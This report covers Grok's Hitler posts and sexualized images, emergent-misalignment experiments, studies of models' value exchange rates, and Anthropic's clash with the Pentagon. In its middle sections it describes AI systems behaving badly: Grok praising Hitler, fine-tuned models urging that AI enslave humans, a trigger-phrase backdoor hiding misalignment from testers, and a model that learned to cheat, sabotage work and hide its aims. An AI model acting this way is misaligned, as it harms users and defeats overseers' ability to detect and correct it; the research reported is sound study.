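Narrow bills have had less success with Republican lawmakers. By October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most powerful models. Democrats governed all three states. Still, the laws' narrow definitions may have protected them from one kind of attack. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers. He could not easily have said that about California's SB 53, although his order threatened it too. Supporting SB 53 also did not protect Anthropic from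 accusations that it was making "woke AI".

In Britain, events in 2026 seem to have done more than the institute's change of name to make governments willing to act. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the range of safe and useful actions open to governments had seemed to shrink after he joined, but had recently "expanded enormously". He didn't give a cause, though he mentioned that the institute's results on Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, had attracted wide attention in the British government and abroad. New evidence of what models could do is a more likely reason than the institute's decision to drop bias from its programme, which it had made more than a year earlier.

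## Grok, and experiments on whether offensive output and misalignment are separate problems

Many safety advocates regarded rules on offensive text as unrelated to preventing catastrophe. Musk wanted his chatbot Grok to be less "woke" than its rivals, which makes it a rough test of this view. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. Earlier that year, researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it praise Nazis and say that AI should enslave people.

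### Grok's posts about Hitler

Grok replies publicly to users who tag it on X. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Two days later, the company instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that xAI used the new system prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

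On 8 July, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in a flood at a Christian camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames, which it said were often Jewish, kept appearing in left-wing activism. A user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the Wolfenstein video games.

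Musk said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI gave a longer explanation that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. After experimenting with the prompt, its engineers blamed lines that told Grok to:

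- tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging replies ahead of its "core values" and echo hateful posts from earlier in a conversation. The timing is plausible, since sixteen hours after the update was 6 p.m. on the US east coast, about when Grok began disowning its posts.

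xAI blamed the old instructions rather than the one it had added on purpose two days earlier. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if solid evidence supported them. xAI didn't publish its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

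xAI's instructions to Grok about politics had embarrassed the company, as Google's instructions to Gemini had embarrassed Google. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, calls the episode "a warning shot" in its video *MechaHitler*. But xAI, like Google, could stop the problem by switching the feature off.

### Sexualized images and the regulators

At the end of December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photos of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

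Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship.

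This was mostly a trust and safety failure. Grok did what users asked, and xAI had released the feature without adequate safeguards. The regulators could act under laws on online platforms and intimate images without deciding whether Grok had goals of its own. The harm to the people in the photos was serious even though it was not a step towards human extinction.

### Whether "MechaHitler" shows alien goals

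Yudkowsky had wanted to keep work on extinction separate from other complaints about AI, but he and Soares use the Hitler episode in their case that AI could kill everyone. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another online supplement to their book, they distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help people from one with stranger drives that usually lead to helpful behaviour. The two would behave alike most of the time, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual cases. They list six that they say fit the theory of "alien drives", including "MechaHitler", an early version of Anthropic's Claude that schemed and blackmailed during tests, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions.

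Yudkowsky and Soares can see offensive posts as a symptom and still think, without contradiction, that content filters do little to prevent extinction. A doctor can similarly see a rash as a sign of a dangerous infection without thinking that skin cream will cure the infection.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the evidence. Critics of Mechanize, the company the three founded, say its work will destroy the world. The paper argues that praising Hitler is a human kind of evil rather than an alien one, because Hitler was human. It also says that such behaviour is rare, and that a theory about AI's hidden motives should make predictions testable on current models. One reader answered that an AI's preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster.

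*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between them, arguing that the worry about alien drives has "real force" but is less alarming than Yudkowsky thinks.

xAI had told Grok to match the tone of the posts around it, and some of those posts were antisemitic. If, as xAI says, this caused the Hitler posts, they are weak evidence of hidden goals. The blackmail tests are more relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument because they involve a model pursuing an aim against the wishes of the people in charge.

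### Teaching a model to write insecure code

A controlled experiment can show whether one fault causes another, which is hard to tell from a public scandal. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published one in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through its normal safety training, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained no insults, politics or talk of AI taking over.

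The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party and what it thought about women and men. A second model scored each answer, and the researchers counted those with very low scores as misaligned, leaving out incoherent ones.

On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests, or suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

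Betley and colleagues used several controls to find out what had caused the change:

- **Secure code.** They trained another copy on similar requests with safe answers. It didn't become misaligned, so programming practice alone was not the cause.
- **Insecure code for teaching.** In a third set of examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misalignment almost disappeared.
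- **Harmful requests.** They trained a fourth copy to comply with harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

The teaching examples suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code. The model that complied with harmful requests is the most useful for judging content rules, because it had largely lost its refusals without becoming generally hostile to people. The insecure-code model was hostile but still refused many harmful requests. A company that measures only how often its model refuses would therefore have wrongly ranked the insecure-code model as better aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also distinguishes weakened refusals from emergent misalignment and measures them separately.

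Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers with the phrase and almost none without it. Testers who didn't know the phrase would probably have thought the model was safe.

The experiment gives some support to Musk's earlier claim that teaching AI to give "woke" answers is dangerous because it teaches AI to lie, since training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to others. But the researchers didn't test progressive answers, and their training examples put users at risk without warning them, which is very different from an evasive answer about average heights. The same reasoning could apply to Grok, because Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on, and Czopek found that the replies included false claims about vaccines and second-hand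 smoke.

### A shared cause inside the model

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with different models and training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but reduced the misaligned rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Dishonesty was therefore related to the other faults, but correcting it didn't fully correct them.

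One explanation is that the model has already learned many kinds of character from its training text, including villains. If it then learns to give secretly harmful advice, the easiest adjustment may be to act as a harmful character in every context. OpenAI researchers found evidence for this in June 2025, when they identified a "toxic persona" pattern in a model's internal activity that helped control the effect. Training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

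*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the idea more directly. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. The directions existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad data raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Together, these two results are good evidence that the directions help cause misalignment in those models.

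*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions produce many more bad answers than others after such training. They could partly predict which questions would do so from the model's internal activity before the training.

If the persona explanation is right, praise for Hitler and talk of enslaving humanity can come from the same change in a model. They may appear together because writers often give villains both traits. Someone testing for dangerous goals would then have a reason to take sudden racist output seriously, even if they didn't care about the offensive text itself. But most of the experiments start with harmful training and find offensive answers afterward. They don't show that a model allowed to tell crude jokes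 will go on to seek power.

Inoffensive answers are also poor evidence that a model is safe. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks in a setting resembling the company's real training. The model began to sabotage work and hide its aims, although nobody had trained it to do so. After they applied RLHF with ordinary chat questions, it behaved well in chats but was still misaligned on some agentic tasks. Content rules that could have caught the insecure-code model's remarks about Nazis would have missed this remaining misalignment.

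### Exchange rates between lives

In the same month as the insecure-code experiment, the Center for AI Safety, which works on extinction risk, published *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested whether language models have consistent preferences, and found that GPT-4o's choices valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. A safety organisation thus produced one of the best-known pieces of evidence for complaints about "woke AI".

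The researchers begin by describing two possible states of the world, such as saving some number of people in one country or another, and asking which the model would prefer. It must answer "A" or "B". They repeat the question with the options reversed, because a model may favour whichever comes first. They did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models.

They then fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a score that predicts the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

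P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. They also contradicted themselves less, preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled cases.

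To compare lives, the researchers ask about different numbers of people in each country and fit a curve,

U(N) = *a* ln(N) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people saved. The logarithm means that each additional life adds less utility than the one before. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gives the same utility as a given number in another.

Suppose the curves for two countries both have *a* = 1, but *b* is 2.3 higher for the second. Saving one person in the second country then has the same utility as saving e^2.3, or about 10, people in the first. If a change of wording halves the gap to 1.15, the exchange rate falls to about 3. Because the rate grows exponentially with the gap, a dramatic exchange rate may come from a fairly small difference in scores.

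By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly 10 American lives. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. In *AI from the river to the sea Palestine*, an article for Pirate Wires, the writer Arctotherium highlighted another comparison from the same results, in which one Nigerian life was worth about 20 American lives.

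Mazeika and colleagues also tested models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals. The models had similar preferences, which were left of centre, as earlier studies had found. The comparison with politicians is less reliable, because the researchers had another language model guess what each politician would choose. They then trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census data, and this reduced its political bias.

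### How stable the exchange rates are

A LessWrong user reran part of the experiment and noticed that the question didn't say what would happen to the people in the option the model rejected. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is plainly good, but the same news about someone in the United States also suggests that malaria may be spreading there. A model's preference for the Nigerian news therefore doesn't necessarily show that it values Nigerians more.

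The user therefore rewrote each option to say that one group would live and the other would die. The results for GPT-4o changed considerably:

| Comparison | Original wording | Explicit wording |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the countries stayed the same, but most of the gap disappeared. Mazeika replied that his team had meant to ask about news, and that the two wordings describe different states of the world. He accepted that the models have no single utility function. He also said that letting a model reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1, although he thought its quick answers still showed preferences in a meaningful sense.

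*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the high-level results didn't replicate when a model wasn't forced to choose and could say it was indifferent. In separate tests of cultural values, changing only the order or format of the possible answers often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

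Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, and saving lives still ranked above receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. In school essays, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other settings.

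Even a stable preference may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models and could predict about 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other documents, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promises chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the winning version in 76.8% of comparisons, which shows they could do better work.

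Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer connection between preferences and behaviour. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting still only answers a hypothetical question. Together, the studies suggest that some models had a real slant in their answers to these questions, though the exact exchange rates depended heavily on the wording. They don't show that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person if its decision had real consequences.

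### Whether companies designed the slants

Some of Grok's political behaviour was certainly deliberate. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had removed the instruction. In May, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to the prompt, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. Someone had chosen the subject but presumably did not intend Grok to raise it in unrelated conversations.

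Other behaviour seems to have arisen from training. Grok 4's displayed reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts before answering questions on abortion or immigration, according to The Decoder. xAI explained that the model identified itself as xAI's and looked for the company's opinion. Publicity about one failure also helped to cause another. When users asked Grok for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" jokes, according to xAI.

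After Grok praised Hitler, Musk complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both extremes by changing the prompt. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he blamed the internet, which he said contained far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense.

Probably no one at OpenAI chose the exchange rates between countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that different companies' models became more alike in their preferences as they improved, and suggested that overlapping training text was the cause. When Arctotherium tested newer models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave very similar results on race to GPT-5, which would be odd if the slant came from the politics of Californian employees. Trhlik and colleagues also found that whether a model favoured richer or poorer countries didn't simply depend on where its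 developer was based.

But human raters at several companies could have rewarded similar answers, and newer models often learn from text that older models produced. Comparing each model before and after its chat training would help distinguish between these explanations, as it would for the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues.

Arctotherium found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, whose choices treated races and sexes about equally, and believed that xAI had done this on purpose. xAI hasn't confirmed it. If Arctotherium was right, a company can remove this kind of slant when it tries. The test results also depended heavily on wording. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigrant group and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although the terms describe largely the same people. A model could produce this result without any policy on immigration, just by learning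 the tone in which people use each phrase.

### Alignment as a method of censorship

If companies can change a model's values, so can a government that wants to silence its critics. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, a 2025 essay for Reboot, Wang and Göksel argue that all AI alignment is censorship. Their concerns are mostly left-wing. They imagine ChatGPT refusing to help an American who urgently needs abortion care, or scolding a parent who asks about a queer child.

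They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states or corporations, and add that it isn't always wrong. By this definition, RLHF, system prompts, output filters and the removal of training data can all be censorship. Before the 2024 US election, for example, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures.

Wang and Göksel think debates about AI safety focus on models or users becoming too powerful and overlook the companies and governments that control the models. They call the debate over existential risk a distraction. They also expect AI companies to censor more than social media companies do, because AI companies may be legally responsible for what their models produce.

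Their definition fits refusals and filters well but doesn't cover all alignment work. Training a model not to delete a customer's files or lie about the tests it has run doesn't keep information from anybody. The power of AI companies also doesn't rule out a model escaping their control, so a person can reasonably worry about both.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a more limited argument in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They describe alignment methods as dual-use, like nuclear physics, and count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users.

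China is the main example. Its internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 that the models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Censorship can also spread without any instruction, as when some Western models avoid sensitive subjects if prompted in simplified Chinese because the available training text in that language has already been censored.

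Some people cite Musk's changes to Grok as a case of an owner using alignment methods to promote his own politics. Grok's posts about Hitler show how badly such an attempt can go wrong, but a more reliable method would have helped Musk get the opinions he wanted. Some of Christiano's readers had feared that AI companies would use alignment this way, and the argument applies whether the person in control is a progressive manager, a conservative billionaire or a party official.

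Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm, especially as AI systems act with less supervision. They also want more disclosure from companies about how they train models, independent tests for censorship, and enough competition to give users a choice. They acknowledge that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning a model. They note that some people might even value jailbreaks as a way around censorship, much as people in repressive countries use VPNs to reach blocked websites.

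### What the technical connection means for policy

Safety advocates who said that content rules had nothing to do with alignment overstated their case. Companies use the same training methods for both, and in some experiments a single change inside a model made it give racist answers and express hostility to humanity. Researchers have good reason to study such answers even if they think adults should be free to read them.

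But a common cause doesn't determine which harms the law should address. A racist post, a fake nude photo of a child and an AI that escapes human control differ greatly in severity and in who can prevent them. Regulators investigated Grok's images under laws that don't cover loss of control. California's SB 53 does cover it, but not offensive images. A legislator could support either kind of law, both or neither and still accept the experiments' results.

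## Anthropic accused of making "woke AI", 2025–2026

In October 2025 a White House adviser linked Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to "woke AI". In February 2026 President Trump called the company "woke" while ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic was an unlikely target for this complaint. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

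### Clark's essay and Sacks's charges

On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a recent speech in his newsletter, *Import AI 431* (2025). He compared people in 2025 to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thought people who looked closely at AI would find "a real and mysterious creature". He said that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool, and that AI systems were starting to write code for their successors. He also recalled an AI that he and Amodei had described in 2016, which was supposed to win a boat race but never finished because it kept driving in circles to hit the same high-scoring target, catching fire as it did so.

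Clark wanted the public to make AI companies share data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. He said nothing about political bias or offensive speech.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

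Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks also accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" by supporting state laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) describes the dispute as one about state rules as much as federal ones. Anthropic had opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and then endorsed California's SB 53.

SB 53 has no rules on bias, so Anthropic's support for it could not directly bring in "woke AI". Sacks had a better argument about the proposed ban on state AI laws, because Anthropic's opposition to it helped preserve state laws against algorithmic discrimination. But many Republicans had opposed the ban too.

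### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to Anthropic's Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He said Anthropic hired both Republicans and Democrats. On startups, he noted that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

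Amodei cited two outside studies on bias. In January 2025, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most other major companies' models. In a study Stanford researchers reported that May, participants rated many competitors' models as more biased than Anthropic's. Both studies came out before Anthropic's newest models, and a model can be less biased than most and still lean left. Amodei acknowledged that no company's model was balanced in every reply and that developers never fully control what their models produce. Scott Alexander had said much the same about ChatGPT in 2022.

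In December, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington to repair relations, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

On 13 November 2025, between the statement and the Washington trip, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Fortune (2025) connected the post to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", which by then included Trump's July order. But Anthropic had been publishing results from a manual version of the post's bias test since February.

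The test uses paired prompts:

1. The testers write two requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy.
2. The model answers both.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores badly for even-handedness.
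4. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its company's system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
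| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considered the top four models about equal, which put Claude roughly level with Grok, Musk's alternative to "woke" AI. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus refused 5% of requests, Sonnet 3%, Llama 9% and Grok almost none.

Anthropic wrote the questions, chose the definition of fairness and used its own model as the grader. To check the grading, it had GPT-5 score some of the answers, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The two models differed most over Llama's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

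The system prompts are a bigger problem. Anthropic tested Claude with its chatbot's system prompt, in which it had recently told Claude to behave in the even-handed ways the post describes. Gemini and GPT-5 had no system prompt, though Gemini still came first. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to include these instructions, so the scores may not apply to those products. The test also covered mainly American politics, used only one reply per request and weighted every topic equally.

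Even-handedness also does not show which side a model would choose. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still favour gun control whenever a user made it pick. An outside test of 2,500 questions in July 2025 measured models' positions on a scale where 0.5 was the political centre and higher scores were further left. Claude Opus 4 was the most centrist at 0.646, followed by Grok 4 at 0.655, and GPT-4.1 was furthest left at 0.745.

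Anthropic conceded that nobody agrees on how to define or measure political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that OpenAI had announced a month earlier that GPT-5 was its least biased model yet, also based on its own test. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, so critics could rerun the test with another grader or different topics.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

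American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the later dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of AI to kill without a human decision.

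In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

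Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, did not want any supplier to have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026, he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

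Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. He called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism. He announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

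Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA began cutting off access. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next morning, his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What the two limits covered

Neither limit concerned bias or offensive speech, so a user who asked Claude for a racist joke would not have broken either one. They were contract terms rather than content rules, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the military's prompts or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

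Michael's four-page memo gave other reasons for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, that it had been hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation the executive questioned was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. Michael listed "hidden biases" with "backdoors" as dangers of depending on a hostile supplier, not as left-wing answers.

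The government's lawyers came closest to raising content rules when they cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025, the agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

The surveillance limit overlaps with AI ethics, which studies privacy. But people outside the left also oppose mass surveillance. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a joint brief supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, joined another.

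### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Lin struck down the designation under the older law. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to installed models and was arguing mainly that it could not trust the company.

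On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority decided that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not change an installed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military would need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law addressed deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's openly stated limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same threat.

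The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, but neither attributed the action to biased answers from Claude. Lin found that the government had punished a company for speaking, which is awkward for an administration that presented its order against "woke AI" as a defence of free speech.

The appeals ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive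 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). At the end of November, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force.

### From "woke" to "regulatory capture"

The government could call Anthropic "woke" on social media, but in court it had to show that the company met a legal definition of a security risk. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche called the decision a victory for "military readiness". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". By May, the Pentagon was arguing that Anthropic's "ideological" views on AI safety made it unreliable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Fortune reported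 in June that anonymous officials had portrayed Amodei as arrogant and aloof during a dispute over export controls.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with leading companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and five others had agreed, as part of the accord, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Officials can't easily dismiss all safety work as "woke" when they are also asking companies for safety teams.

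In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He had said the same of Clark's essay thirteen months earlier. One reply isn't enough to show that officials had dropped the "woke" label, especially since Sacks had used both charges in 2025. But regulatory capture is the more relevant objection to Amodei's plan, because strict rules could help Anthropic, even though it would have to follow them too, if newer competitors found them harder to meet.

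### The case that Anthropic leans left

Critics have good evidence about the politics of Anthropic's people. Amodei once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, repeated Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had hired officials behind Biden's AI policy. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump. Amodei's answer that Anthropic hires from both parties is fair, but AE Studio's survey found that hardly any alignment researchers call themselves conservative.

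Such a company might build its own outlook into Claude without meaning to. Anthropic tells Claude to use neutral words and stick to the facts, but someone has to decide whether "illegal alien" or "undocumented immigrant" is neutral and which questions the facts have settled. If nearly everyone who decides has similar politics, they may mistake their own vocabulary for the neutral one. A paired-prompt test may miss this, because the people who write it include only the questions they already see as disputed.

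The available measurements suggest that Claude does lean left, but no more than its main rivals, including Grok. They don't support singling out Anthropic.

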